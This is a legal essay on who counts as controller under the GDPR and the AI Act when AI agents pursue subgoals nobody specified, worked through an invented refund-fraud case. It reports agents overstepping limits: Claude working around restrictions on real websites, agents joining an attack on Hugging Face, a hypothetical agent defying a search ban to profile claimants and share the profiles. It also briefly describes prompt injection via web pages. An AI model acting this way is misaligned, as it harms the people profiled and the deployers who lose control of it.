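Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, contains better examples of unspecified subgoals. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. But when Anthropic uses its own model internally, it is again both model provider and deployer. The website operators were affected but had no part in setting up the agent. The incidents of 2026 therefore leave little doubt that agents adopt serious subgoals nobody gave them, but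 they are almost no help in deciding which of several suppliers determined such a subgoal.

### Choosing an agent as a choice of purposes

Reed and colleagues have the most direct answer, which is that the deployer determined it. They argue as follows:

1. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, a controller must achieve the required outcomes and be able to prove it, so taking care is not enough.
2. A controller that chooses an agent able to determine purposes and means has, by that choice, made a decision about both.
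3. The agent's later actions are inseparable from that decision, so the controller is liable for them.

Reed and colleagues cite several enforcement decisions in support. French, British, Italian and Greek authorities held Clearview AI responsible when its software scraped and indexed more than three billion facial images. In March 2023, the Italian authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, which, by their account, was including personal data in its answers without a legal ground. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, then argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data-protection authority rejected that argument.

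These decisions are good evidence that an organisation can't blame its software. They are weaker evidence about layered deployments, because each concerned an organisation's responsibility for a system it ran itself. The argument also starts with a controller choosing an agent, so it assumes we already know who the controller is, which is what we are trying to find out in a layered deployment. The vendor, too, chose a model that plans for itself, and built a product around it. We would need a reason to count the customer's choice as a decision about purposes but not the vendor's.

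Reed and colleagues also acknowledge that the law does not hold people responsible for everything a human agent or a machine does on their behalf. Their responsibility depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. Reed and colleagues call it "doctrinally incoherent" to hold one company responsible for the whole of a result to which several contributed.

The CJEU's requirement that a controller have a purpose of its own largely answers both points. The deployer switches the agent on to get its own work done, whereas the vendor may only want its fee. Foresight matters more for fault than for controller status, since Google was the controller of data about Mr Costeja that nobody there had decided to collect. The argument is therefore convincing for subgoals that help with the deployer's task, but much less so for steps that contribute nothing to it, because buying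 a tool for one job isn't obviously a decision to do whatever else the tool can do.

### A means that needs no author

One could also argue that nobody needs to have determined the subgoal. On this view, the purpose is the goal the deployer set, and the subgoal is only a way of reaching it. A controller does not have to pick every step. An employer that hires a travel agency doesn't tell it which airline to phone first, but people would still say the call has a controller.

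This is probably right for most of what an agent does. It is less convincing when the subgoal determines whose data the agent collects or who receives them. These are essential means, which the EDPB reserves for the controller, so someone should have decided them even if nobody did.

A controller that fails to make a choice reserved for controllers still seems to be the controller. An employer that never sets a storage period for its personnel files, for example, has broken the rules about those files but is still responsible for them. By the same reasoning, the deployer would still be the controller.

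If the subgoal is only a means, the deployer's existing purpose covers it, and the deployer needs to show only that the step was necessary and otherwise lawful. If the deployer determined a new purpose when it chose the agent, it needs to justify that purpose and tell people about it. A deployer's lawyers will usually prefer to treat the subgoal as a means, but that view may not hold if the subgoal meets the tests for a separate purpose, for example because the data remain after the task ends.

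### Joint control with those who shaped the agent

A subgoal arises only when an agent has both a disposition to pursue it and an occasion to do so. The parties that trained the model or wrote its default instructions supplied the disposition, and the deployer supplied the occasion by giving the agent a task and access to data. If neither contribution alone would have led to the processing, the parties look like joint controllers that took converging decisions.

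Technical investigators think about causes in a similar way. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know which "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced them. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related point about the AI Act, which assumes that the law can divide responsibility among human actors with clearly separate roles. They think this assumption becomes "brittle" when agents act and adapt by themselves, and they call the result a "many-hands problem".

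But a company can help cause an operation without having a purpose for it, and one that finished training a model a year ago usually has no use for a particular customer's photographs. Supporters of joint control could reply that a general commercial purpose was enough in *Russmedia*, and that if persistent agents sell better, the model provider profits from persistence and so has a commercial purpose for what it leads to. This reply is only partly persuasive, because Russmedia made money from publishing advertisements, including the one that harmed the woman, while a company that sells a trained model for a fixed price earns nothing extra when the model later searches for someone. Joint control fits a trainer that wanted the operation or gains from it, but not every company whose training made the operation more likely.

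### No controller at all

The remaining possibility is that nobody determined the subgoal. "Determining" a purpose seems to involve a decision, so if no person decided that these data should be processed for this reason, the operation has no controller. Reed and colleagues cite legal scholars who describe an "accountability gap" of this kind. They also quote the Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's financial regulator, on a potential gap between the results of AI decisions and a regulator's ability to identify a responsible party.

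Leaving these subgoals without a controller would undercut the CJEU's broad definition of the term and reward the company that specified least. An employer could give its agent a vague goal and full access, then claim that it had decided nothing in particular. The CJEU would be very unlikely to accept that argument when the employer benefited from the result.

Still, a broad definition can't create a purpose where there is none. In each of its cases, the CJEU could identify something the party wanted from the processing. If the travel agent misreads a web page and emails the employee's passport scan to a stranger, the email does nothing for the trip, and neither the employer nor any supplier wanted it.

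Even then, the employee may still be protected. The employer was already the controller for storing her passport details and had to keep them secure, so she can complain about the security failure without proving that anyone had a purpose for the email. This works for data that a controller already held, but not for data that the agent collects from outside without serving any party's purpose, because none of the parties was responsible for those data beforehand.

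### An invented case: refund fraud

The following case is invented, but it starts with a customer service agent that retrieves order histories and processes refunds, which Nannini and colleagues list as a common type of agent.

An online shoe retailer tells its agent to reduce refund fraud. The vendor runs the agent for a flat monthly fee. A fine-tuner adapted the underlying model to handle complaints, received a single payment from the vendor and kept no data. The model provider hosts the adapted model and uses prompts only to deliver the service. The retailer tells customers in its privacy notice that it checks refund claims against its order and delivery records.

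A customer claims that her boots never arrived. Without being asked, the agent searches for her on social media and finds a photograph of her in what look like the same boots. It then searches for other claimants and saves a profile of each, with their photographs, apparent income and recent holidays. Finally, it sends the profiles to a second agent, which a delivery company uses to decide which parcels need a signature.

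On these facts, the CJEU's test probably gives these results:

| Operation | Retailer | Vendor | Fine-tuner | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the claim and the order | Controller | Processor | No role | Processor |
| Searching social media | Very probably controller | Probably processor | No role | Processor |
| Building and keeping profiles | Probably controller | Probably processor | No role | Processor |
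| Sending profiles to the delivery company | Controller if this helps to reduce its fraud, otherwise unclear | Probably processor | No role | Processor |

All four answers agree about reading the claim, because this step is fully specified. The retailer wants to know whether it owes a refund, and the vendor and the model provider handle the claim on its behalf.

**Searching social media.** Under Reed and colleagues' argument, the retailer determined the search by giving this job to an agent that could search the web. If the search is treated only as a means, the retailer is still the controller, but there has been a breach, because social media posts are a new type of data that it never approved. Joint control fits poorly here. The model provider trained a generally capable model, the fine-tuner trained it to handle complaints, and the vendor included a search tool because customers expect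 one. None of them gains anything from the photograph. Nobody at the retailer thought of looking at social media, but the retailer wanted to know which claims were false, and the search was an attempt to find out.

As controller, the retailer would probably be responsible for a search that it had no right to make. Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, a company may have a legitimate interest in processing that is "strictly necessary" to prevent fraud. Running a search on every claimant is hard to defend on that basis if a delivery record would settle most claims. The retailer would also have to tell claimants about the search, under Article 14.

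**Building profiles.** The photographs may show that a claimant is pregnant or attends a particular church. Article 9 has an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but it wouldn't cover a picture that a friend posted. Reed and colleagues note that agents imitate causal reasoning and can confuse correlation with causation. The agent might notice that several dishonest claimants had posted holiday pictures and treat holidays as a sign of fraud. An honest customer could then lose her refund.

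A profile that the agent deletes after deciding a claim is part of that decision. If the agent keeps the profile for the next claim, keeping it is harder to describe as just a means of deciding the first. But the retailer's goal has no end date, so it covers future claims too. Such a broad goal makes it easier to treat the retailer as the controller, but it does not specify a purpose for the profile. The vendor has no use for the profiles, even if the agent kept them because of the vendor's default memory settings.

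Sending the profiles to the delivery company is the most doubtful step, and who counts as the controller depends on what the disclosure was for. If the delivery company will now demand signatures from suspicious customers, the retailer will lose less money to false claims. The disclosure then serves the retailer's goal, and the retailer is probably its controller.

Suppose instead that the delivery company's agent asked for the profiles to reduce that company's own insurance costs, and the retailer's agent complied. METR's findings about agents that took on one another's assignments make this fairly plausible. The delivery company has a purpose for collecting the profiles. The retailer gets nothing, and nobody there agreed to send the profiles, whereas the shop in *Fashion ID* had at least implicitly accepted the transmission in return for publicity. Under Reed and colleagues' argument, the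 retailer would still be responsible, because it chose an agent that could message outsiders. The CJEU hasn't decided such a case. Either way, the retailer would have to answer for the profiles' security, since it was probably already their controller.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact and leaves the rest of the case as it was.

| Changed fact | Does the answer change? | How far does the case law go? |
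|---|---|---|
| The vendor pools profiles across its clients | Yes, the vendor is a controller for the pool | Far enough for the pool, less clearly for the searches |
| The fine-tuner rewarded fraud detection alone | Probably not | No judgment on influence through training |
| The retailer saw the logs and continued | It removes most of the doubt about the retailer | Far enough for later searches |
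| The retailer had forbidden outside searches | Possibly | Silent |

**The vendor pools the profiles** so that each client can see who has claimed refunds from other shops. It does this to sell a better product, and it decides who can see the data, so it is a controller for the pool. If the retailer knew about the pool and contributed its profiles in return for access, the two are probably joint controllers for that contribution, much like the shop and Facebook. If the vendor hid the pool from the retailer, the vendor alone set its purpose.

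The searches are harder to classify. Every search now adds to the vendor's product, but after *IAB Europe* that interest probably doesn't make the vendor a joint controller unless it also influences the searches. The vendor supplied the search tool and the memory. If it designed them to feed the pool, it is probably a joint controller for the searches as well, but probably not if it only decided afterwards to reuse what it found in the memory.

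This variation changes the answer because people at the vendor decided to create the pool. If the profiles had spread between clients only because the vendor failed to separate the memories of the clients' agents, the vendor would have a serious security problem but no purpose of its own.

**Suppose the fine-tuner rewarded only fraud detection**, giving the model a point for every fraud it caught and taking none away for intrusive searches or false accusations. This might explain the agent's behaviour better than anything the retailer did. But the fine-tuner sold the model for a single payment and learns nothing from the searches, so it has no evident purpose for them.

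The CJEU has not ruled on influence exerted through training. A claimant could compare the fine-tuner with the Jehovah's Witnesses community, but the community benefited from its preachers' notes. The comparison would be much stronger if the fine-tuner received a share of every refund the retailer refused.

As with model providers, this is an uncomfortable result, since the fine-tuner could have prevented the searches cheaply by penalising them in training.

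A manager at the retailer reads the logs in March, notices the searches and lets the agent continue. From then on, the subgoal counts as specified because the retailer has approved it, much as the shop in *Fashion ID* knowingly embedded the Like button. The manager's decision doesn't change who determined the searches in January and February, but it makes it harder for the retailer to claim that they were against its wishes.

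Reed and colleagues note that companies may prefer minimal monitoring, because it lets them plausibly claim ignorance, while careful monitoring creates evidence against them. This incentive is weaker for controller status than for sanctions, since ignorance of the particular data didn't help Google or Russmedia. But it is often unclear what a company has "seen". A manager who looked only at a chart of falling refund costs has approved the result without knowing about the searches.

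**The retailer had forbidden outside searches.** In this hardest variation, the retailer's instructions limit the agent to the retailer's own records, but the agent searches social media anyway. Reed and colleagues' argument still applies, because the retailer chose the agent and the search served its goal of catching fraud. But it is difficult to describe the search as the retailer's chosen means when the retailer had expressly ruled it out. The training may explain why the agent ignored the instruction, but nobody who trained it wanted this search. The view that there is no controller is most plausible here.

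An analogy with employees supports holding the retailer responsible. The EDPB presumes that an organisation is in control of its employees' data processing, except when staff take data for their own ends. Software has no purposes of its own in the legal sense, so the exception would never apply to an agent and the presumption would stand. However, the EDPB wrote the presumption for people, and the CJEU has not extended it to agents.

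How the retailer imposed the ban probably matters too. If it only added a sentence to the system prompt and left the search tool on, it still equipped the agent to search. The events of 2026 are a good reason not to rely on such a sentence. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. If the retailer removed the tool and the agent reached the web by a route nobody knew about, the retailer's only contribution was to use an agent for the job.

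The customer with the boots may not need to wait for the CJEU to decide whether that is enough. If the retailer relies on the photograph to refuse her refund, it is the controller for that use, regardless of who determined the search.

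## Departures from instructions: fault, fines and compensation

A retailer may forbid its agent to search social media and later find that the agent did so anyway. Data-protection law has rules for employees and contractors who disobey instructions, but those rules can make the disobedient party a controller, so they work only if that party is a person or a company.

### When a helper becomes a controller

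Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a contractor acting as a processor becomes a controller if it determines purposes and means itself. If a payroll company sells its client's salary data to a lender, for example, it needs its own legal basis for the sale. The article applies "without prejudice" to the rules on compensation and fines, so the company also remains liable as a processor for disobeying its client's instructions.

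An employee who takes data for their own purposes can also become a controller, as a British case shows. In 2013 Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, received a verbal warning for minor misconduct and bore a grudge. That November, Morrisons asked him to send its entire payroll data to its external auditors. He did so but kept a copy, and early in 2014 he uploaded it to a public file-sharing website. He went to prison, and more than 5,500 of his colleagues sued Morrisons.

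According to the law firm Wiggin, the trial judge held that Skelton, not Morrisons, was the controller of the misused data when he disclosed it. The judge still found Morrisons vicariously liable, meaning liable for its employee's wrong without being at fault itself. The UK Supreme Court reversed that finding in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). The opportunity Skelton's job gave him was not enough to make Morrisons liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business. The case arose under a 1998 British statute, and vicarious liability is a matter of national law, so the judgment does not settle what the GDPR requires.

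Unlike Skelton, who was pursuing a vendetta, the retailer's agent searched social media to catch false refund claims, which was the retailer's business. On the Supreme Court's reasoning, that purpose would count against the retailer if an employee had done the search. But vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who is liable in the first place, and software can't be, because it cannot be a controller or pay damages.

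### The Lithuanian health app

In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (C-683/21, 2023), the CJEU considered a commissioning body that disowned its contractor's work. In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the National Public Health Centre to acquire an IT system for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. Someone who claimed to represent the centre told a company, ITSS, that the centre had selected it to build an app, and copied the centre's director into later emails. Other staff emailed ITSS about the questions the app should ask. The app's privacy policy named both the centre and ITSS as controllers.

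The app was available from 4 April to 26 May, and 3,802 people used it, giving details such as their names, addresses and identification numbers. The centre never signed a contract. On 15 May it asked ITSS to stop mentioning it in the app, and in June it ended the purchase for lack of money. The Lithuanian data-protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre replied that ITSS was the only controller, while ITSS said it was a processor.

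The CJEU held that the centre could be a controller. The app served the centre's aim of managing the pandemic, the centre had planned for it to process users' data, and its staff had taken an active part in deciding the app's questions (paragraphs 32 and 33). It made no difference that the centre had processed no data itself, had no contract, never acquired the app and had not authorised its release (paragraph 35). The privacy policy was relevant only if the centre had agreed, at least implicitly, to be named in it (paragraph 34).

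The only exception was if the centre had expressly objected before the app became available, in which case ITSS would not have been processing the data on its behalf (paragraph 37). The CJEU left the Lithuanian court to check whether the centre had done so. The request of 15 May came far too late to count as such an objection.

Joint control does not require a formal arrangement either. Article 26 obliges joint controllers to agree on how to divide their duties, but they become joint controllers by taking part in determining purposes and means, with or without an agreement (paragraphs 44 to 46). An agent vendor and a deployer that never discussed their roles could therefore still be joint controllers.

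However, each of them must independently meet the definition of a controller (paragraph 41), and it is unclear whether ITSS does. The Lithuanian court had noted that the company was not expected to pursue any aim beyond being paid for the app (paragraph 24). If so, it looks more like the EDPB's payroll company than a joint controller. The CJEU didn't decide the point, which is a pity, because many agent vendors are in the same position.

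The CJEU also ruled that an authority can fine a controller for unlawful processing that a processor carries out on its behalf (paragraph 84). There are three exceptions (paragraph 85):

- The processor acted for its own purposes.
- It processed the data in a way incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements that the controller had set.
- It processed the data in such a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented.

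In any of these situations, the processor counts as a controller under Article 28(10).

### When a processor's agent departs from its task

Suppose the vendor runs the shoe retailer's agent as a processor, and the agent searches social media against the retailer's written instructions.

The vendor gains nothing from the search, so it was not acting for its own purposes. But the search seems incompatible with the arrangements the retailer set. If the retailer left the search tool switched on, or read logs that mentioned the searches and did nothing, an authority could reasonably conclude that it had consented to them.

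If the second or third exception applies, the retailer cannot be fined for the vendor's conduct, and the vendor counts as the controller of the search. This is surprising because the vendor has no purpose of its own, and Article 28(10) refers to a processor that determines purposes and means. But the CJEU listed acting for one's own purposes as only one of three alternatives and attached the same consequence to all three. On a literal reading of paragraph 85, a processor becomes a controller merely by departing far enough from its instructions.

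The judges may have assumed that a company departing from its instructions has decided to do so. Nobody at the vendor decided on this search, so a court could refuse to extend the paragraph to it. The literal reading still seems better, since the second and third exceptions would add little if they also required the processor to have its own purpose. On that reading, a search can have a controller even if the deployer had forbidden it, as long as a separate company runs the agent.

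The exceptions are also easier to rely on when instructions are precise. A retailer that tells its agent only to "reduce refund fraud" has set hardly any arrangements that a search could be incompatible with, so the retailer can still be fined.

The retailer would find it harder to rely on the exception for express objections. In the Lithuanian case, the objection would have been to releasing the app at all. A retailer that forbids one kind of search but keeps the agent running has not objected to the agent's processing as a whole, and still benefits from that processing.

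None of the three exceptions helps a retailer that runs the agent on its own machines, because no processor is involved. The exceptions also do not excuse a controller's own failures. *Roles and responsibilities of data controllers and data processors* (Belleflamme, 2025) describes a €45 million German fine against Vodafone, of which €15 million was for poor monitoring of partner agencies. The agencies brokered contracts on Vodafone's behalf and misused customers' data. The German authority attributed the misuse to Vodafone's lack of effective processes for selecting and auditing the agencies. An authority could similarly fine a retailer that never checked whether its vendor's agent respected the ban.

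### Fault as a condition for fines

The Berlin data-protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen roughly €14.4 million because its group had kept tenants' documents in an electronic archive without the measures needed to erase those it no longer required. A Berlin court closed the case because, in its view, German law allowed a fine against a company only if the authority could first attribute the offence to an individual, such as a director.

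In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), the CJEU rejected that requirement. A company is liable for infringements by anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf (paragraph 44), and an authority need not identify the individual (paragraph 60). The company's management need not have known about the infringement (paragraph 77).

An authority can impose a fine only if the controller committed the infringement intentionally or negligently (paragraph 75). A controller meets this condition if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not realise that it was breaking the GDPR (paragraph 76). The CJEU ruled the same way the same day in the Lithuanian case.

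The first part of the ruling makes it easier to fine a company over an agent, since the authority does not have to find an employee who approved a particular step. The fault condition is harder to apply because software cannot be legally negligent, so the fault has to lie with the people who bought, configured or supervised the agent. For the retailer, the relevant conduct would be running an agent with a web search tool and too few controls.

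After the incidents of 2026, a retailer that relied on one sentence in the system prompt would struggle to deny negligence. If it had removed the tool, tested the agent and watched its logs, there might be no fault and so no fine. The authority could still order the retailer to stop, because the CJEU made fault a condition only for fines.

Reed and colleagues go too far on fines when they argue that a controller has no basis for denying liability for the autonomous actions of its AI. They are closer to the CJEU's position when they describe how the GDPR's seemingly absolute duties soften in practice. They say regulators issue guidance and expect companies to run governance systems, which can reduce risks but not eliminate them. The resulting standard resembles "due diligence", which is somewhat stricter than reasonable care but short of an absolute duty.

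A company at fault can be fined much more than its own size would suggest, because the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit it belongs to (paragraph 57 of *Deutsche Wohnen*). If a small agent vendor belongs to a group with an annual turnover of €10 billion, a 4% ceiling is €400 million.

### Blaming a subordinate

Compensation works differently, as the CJEU explained in *GP v juris GmbH* (C-741/21, 2024). In November 2018, a German lawyer who used the legal database juris objected to receiving marketing. The company still sent him two advertising leaflets the following January and, after he complained again, another in May. When he sued, juris argued that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might have failed to follow instructions.

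The CJEU held that this was not enough:

1. The law presumes that a controller is responsible for the damage, and the controller has to prove that it was not (paragraphs 45 and 46).
2. Employees may process data only on the controller's instructions, and the controller has to make sure that they apply those instructions correctly (paragraphs 47 to 49).
3. It is therefore no defence that the controller gave the right instructions and somebody disobeyed them (paragraph 52).

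If an employee causes a data breach, the controller avoids liability only by proving that no failure in its own duties, including security, caused the damage (paragraph 51). The CJEU added that a rule more lenient to controllers would undermine the right to compensation (paragraph 53).

The judgment does not apply directly to AI agents, because it relies on provisions about people who work under a controller's authority. But it would be odd to excuse a company when software ignores its instructions and not when a clerk does. The controller's general duties to take appropriate technical measures also apply whatever tools it uses. A retailer that argues it told the agent not to act as it did will therefore probably fail.

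Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, thinks a controller may still be able to argue that an employee acted outside his duties and on his own account. Skelton is an example. An agent never acts on its own account, so a controller can't make this argument unless an outsider has taken control of the agent. The outsider might, for instance, hide instructions in a web page that trick the agent into sending him customers' data. He would have his own purposes and could be a controller. The retailer would still have to prove that no failure in its security had contributed.

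The injured person, for her part, must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. The damage need not be serious, and losing control of her data for a short time can be enough if she shows that she actually suffered from it (paragraph 42). The award only compensates, so she gets nothing extra even if the controller behaved outrageously (paragraph 60).

A careful retailer could therefore avoid a fine and still have to pay compensation. For the fine, the authority has to establish the retailer's fault, but in the compensation claim the retailer has to prove that it was not responsible.

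### Paying in full and recovering shares

Belleflamme bases each joint controller's liability for the entire damage on Article 26(3), which lets people exercise their rights against any of them. The clearer basis is Article 82(4), which makes each controller or processor liable for the entire damage if they were involved in the same processing and are responsible for the damage. Under Article 82(5), a party that has paid in full can recover the others' shares.

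Suppose the travel agent emails the employee's passport scan to a stranger, who takes out a loan in her name, and she loses €10,000. A court finds three failures:

| Party | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Gave the agent access to every staff document | 50% |
| Vendor | Did not block outside attachments, as the employer had instructed | 40% |
| Model provider | Left a known security flaw in its service | 10% |

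She claims only from her employer, which pays her €10,000. The employer then recovers €4,000 from the vendor and €1,000 from the model provider, so it bears €5,000. If she had claimed only from the model provider, it would have paid her €10,000 and recovered €9,000 from the other two. If the vendor is bankrupt, she still gets her money, and the company that paid her risks not recovering the vendor's share.

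If the model provider had met its own duties and followed the lawful instructions it was given, it would owe nothing, and the employer and the vendor would divide the €10,000. At the same ratio of five to four, the employer would bear about €5,556 and the vendor about €4,444.

The employer failed to keep the scan secure, and the vendor is liable under Article 82(2) for departing from the employer's lawful instructions, even if it had no reason of its own for doing so. Neither conclusion requires finding a purpose for the email.

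But Article 82 applies only to controllers and processors. A fine-tuner that trained the model to attach documents too readily, but never handled the employee's data, is neither. The employer could recover part of the compensation from it only under other law, such as contract or product liability.

### "The system decided"

Companies may argue in their defence that no human made the decision. Reed and colleagues attribute this defence to the Dutch tax authority in the benefit applicants' case, but the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), recorded a different response from the government.

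In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the AP fined the finance minister, as controller, €2.75 million over the tax authority's use of nationality data. Since 2013 the tax authority's benefits office had used a self-learning algorithm that estimated from dozens of indicators whether an application might contain errors. For childcare benefit, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a manual check if other indicators were also present.

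The minister acknowledged the infringements, did not dispute the facts and said that this should never have happened. The AP's summary of his response contains no argument that the algorithm was to blame, and the facts would have given such an argument little support. The office itself had included the nationality indicator because of what its earlier checks had found. Two of the three infringements did not involve the algorithm. In one, the office kept Dutch applicants' second nationalities without needing them, and in the other, it used nationality when looking for organised fraud.

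According to the AP's 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the tax authority denied in 2017 that it used nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for extra checks. The director of the benefits office corrected this in 2019. The 2017 statement was a false or incomplete account of what the system did, which is different from admitting what it did and blaming the system.

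The AP later fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to the trade publication Nextens. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government called that judgment hard and unmistakable. The fine included €750,000 for inaccurate data and €450,000 for failing to consult the data protection officer during the impact assessment. These were failures in how the organisation ran the list, regardless of whether a person or a machine had added the names.

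Reed and colleagues cite another AP document, its advice on legislation to remedy the benefits scandal, so the tax authority may have raised the defence elsewhere. But the 2021 fine doesn't show whether the defence would succeed, because the minister accepted responsibility.

One version of the defence relies on a lack of human intent. In its investigation report, the AP warned organisations that processing can discriminate even when nobody intends it to, so a lack of intent doesn't make the processing lawful. It doesn't take the processing outside the GDPR either. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU held that the reasons for an operation have no bearing on whether it counts as processing (paragraph 50), so a search that served nobody's purpose is still processing.

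An agent's autonomy is more relevant to fault. A company that took proper precautions and could not reasonably have foreseen what its agent did has a credible argument against a fine. It would need test results, access settings and logs to support that argument, because the agent's autonomy does not show that the company took care.

### Where the purpose still matters

Many disputes about agents can therefore end without a finding on who set the purpose of a particular step:

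| Question | Is that finding needed? |
|---|---|
| Did a processor cause damage by departing from lawful instructions? | No |
| Did a controller fail to secure data it already held? | No |
| Did the deployer choose or monitor its vendor badly? | No, if it is clearly the controller for the main task |
| Did a search for new data have a legal basis? | Usually, because the basis depends on why someone needed the data |
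| Who must inform people about the new data, and erase it? | Yes, unless the processor's departure already makes it the controller |
| Is a company that only trained the model liable under the GDPR? | Yes, because it would have to be a controller |

The questions that need no such finding mostly concern data a controller already held, or damage that has already happened. They are less useful when an agent collects new data and nobody has yet lost money.

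The customer with the boots might learn that a profile of her exists before anyone has refused her refund. She may have no damage to claim for, but she wants to see the profile and have the photograph deleted. The GDPR gives her those rights against a controller, while a processor only has to help the controller respond. The retailer could tell her that it had forbidden the search and that the vendor is responsible, and the vendor could reply that it only runs software for the retailer. If they were joint controllers, Article 26(3) would let her exercise her rights against either of them, but someone would first have to work out who determined the purpose of the search.

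## Allocating duties by role or control instead of purpose

The customer with the boots is stuck because her rights depend on who set a purpose, which is hard to establish. Other laws and reform proposals depend on facts that are often easier to check, such as who put their name on the agent, who changed it or who could have prevented the harm. A subgoal that nobody specified is a good test of these alternatives, because that is where a responsible party is hardest to identify under the GDPR.

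### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, mainly regulates two parties. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. In the Lisbon example, the vendor is the provider of the travel agent and the employer is the deployer. Neither role depends on why the agent opened a calendar. The company that trained the language model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". Nannini and colleagues treat the model and the agent built on it as two regulated objects, with separate duties for each.

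The AI Act uses the word "purpose" differently from the GDPR. A system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider writes it before the sale, and it applies to every customer. Under the GDPR, the controller determines the purpose, and an authority can reconstruct it from what actually happened. A vendor that is only a processor under the GDPR still decides its product's intended purpose under the AI Act.

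A system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties. A system can fall into this category because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment but not booking travel or checking refund claims. The provider of a recruitment agent must manage its risks, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the agent, keep logs and suspend its use if a risk emerges.

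These duties apply whatever subgoals the agent adopts. If a recruitment agent starts searching for candidates' holiday photographs, nobody has to establish the search's purpose before asking whether the vendor tested for such behaviour or the employer checked the logs. This is an advantage over the controller test, but it doesn't help the customer with the boots, because a refund agent is generally not high-risk.

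The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. The regulation mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

### An agent that drifts into a high-risk use

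Suppose an employer asks a general office assistant to plan a team's summer holidays, and the assistant ranks the staff by performance to work out who can be spared. Evaluating workers' performance is a high-risk use, but the employer asked only for a rota and the vendor sold only an office assistant. Article 25(1)(c) makes a party the provider of a high-risk system if it modifies the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, but no person or company did that here.

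CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank on regulation, finds Article 25(1)(c) "not well-suited" to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour. It asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in whose environment it acts. (The series it belongs to had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

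The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a partial answer. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests the opposite. The vendor of the office assistant might therefore have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

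Under the draft guidelines, a vendor that describes its product broadly takes on more duties, which gives it a reason to be specific. Under the GDPR, a broadly worded purpose can instead make an unexpected step seem covered. But the guidelines are not binding, and they still leave a gap if all the vendor's materials clearly exclude staff evaluation. Neither company then intended the ranking, so it is unclear whether the assistant has a high-risk provider.

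A low threshold for changing the intended purpose would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, with duties designed for companies that build AI systems. CERRE gives the example of a company that provides a general assistant to all its employees, some of whom use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates.

Another difficulty is that several agents may produce a result together. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm note, explains that the draft guidelines treat such systems as one if each system's output influences decisions. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the same treatment extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. As with the EDPB's "macro-level" analysis, a company couldn't avoid the rules by dividing recruitment among several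 agents that each look harmless.

But classifying the combination as high-risk doesn't determine who is responsible for it. In a CERRE example, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and the third uses that score to set the threshold for warning nurses that a patient is getting worse. The first vendor updates its model within limits it declared in advance. The update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the third system's warnings may become less reliable because its vendor tested it on the old scores. Each vendor may have followed its own plan, and perhaps no single system changed enough to need a new assessment.

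### Becoming a provider by changing something

A company can become a provider under Article 25 in two other ways. It can put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or make a "substantial modification" to one. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose.

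The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union amended this duty in 2026 to specify that the help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also made breaches subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

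A separate duty requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. The amended text extends this duty to suppliers of AI models but still makes no exception for a supplier that has prohibited high-risk uses. Before the amendments, CERRE asked whether such a supplier might still have to assist, and the new wording leaves that unclear.

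These duties help with risks a supplier knows about. A supplier can warn its customer that the agent tends to retry failed searches, but it can't disclose a subgoal it has never seen. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility split among many companies.

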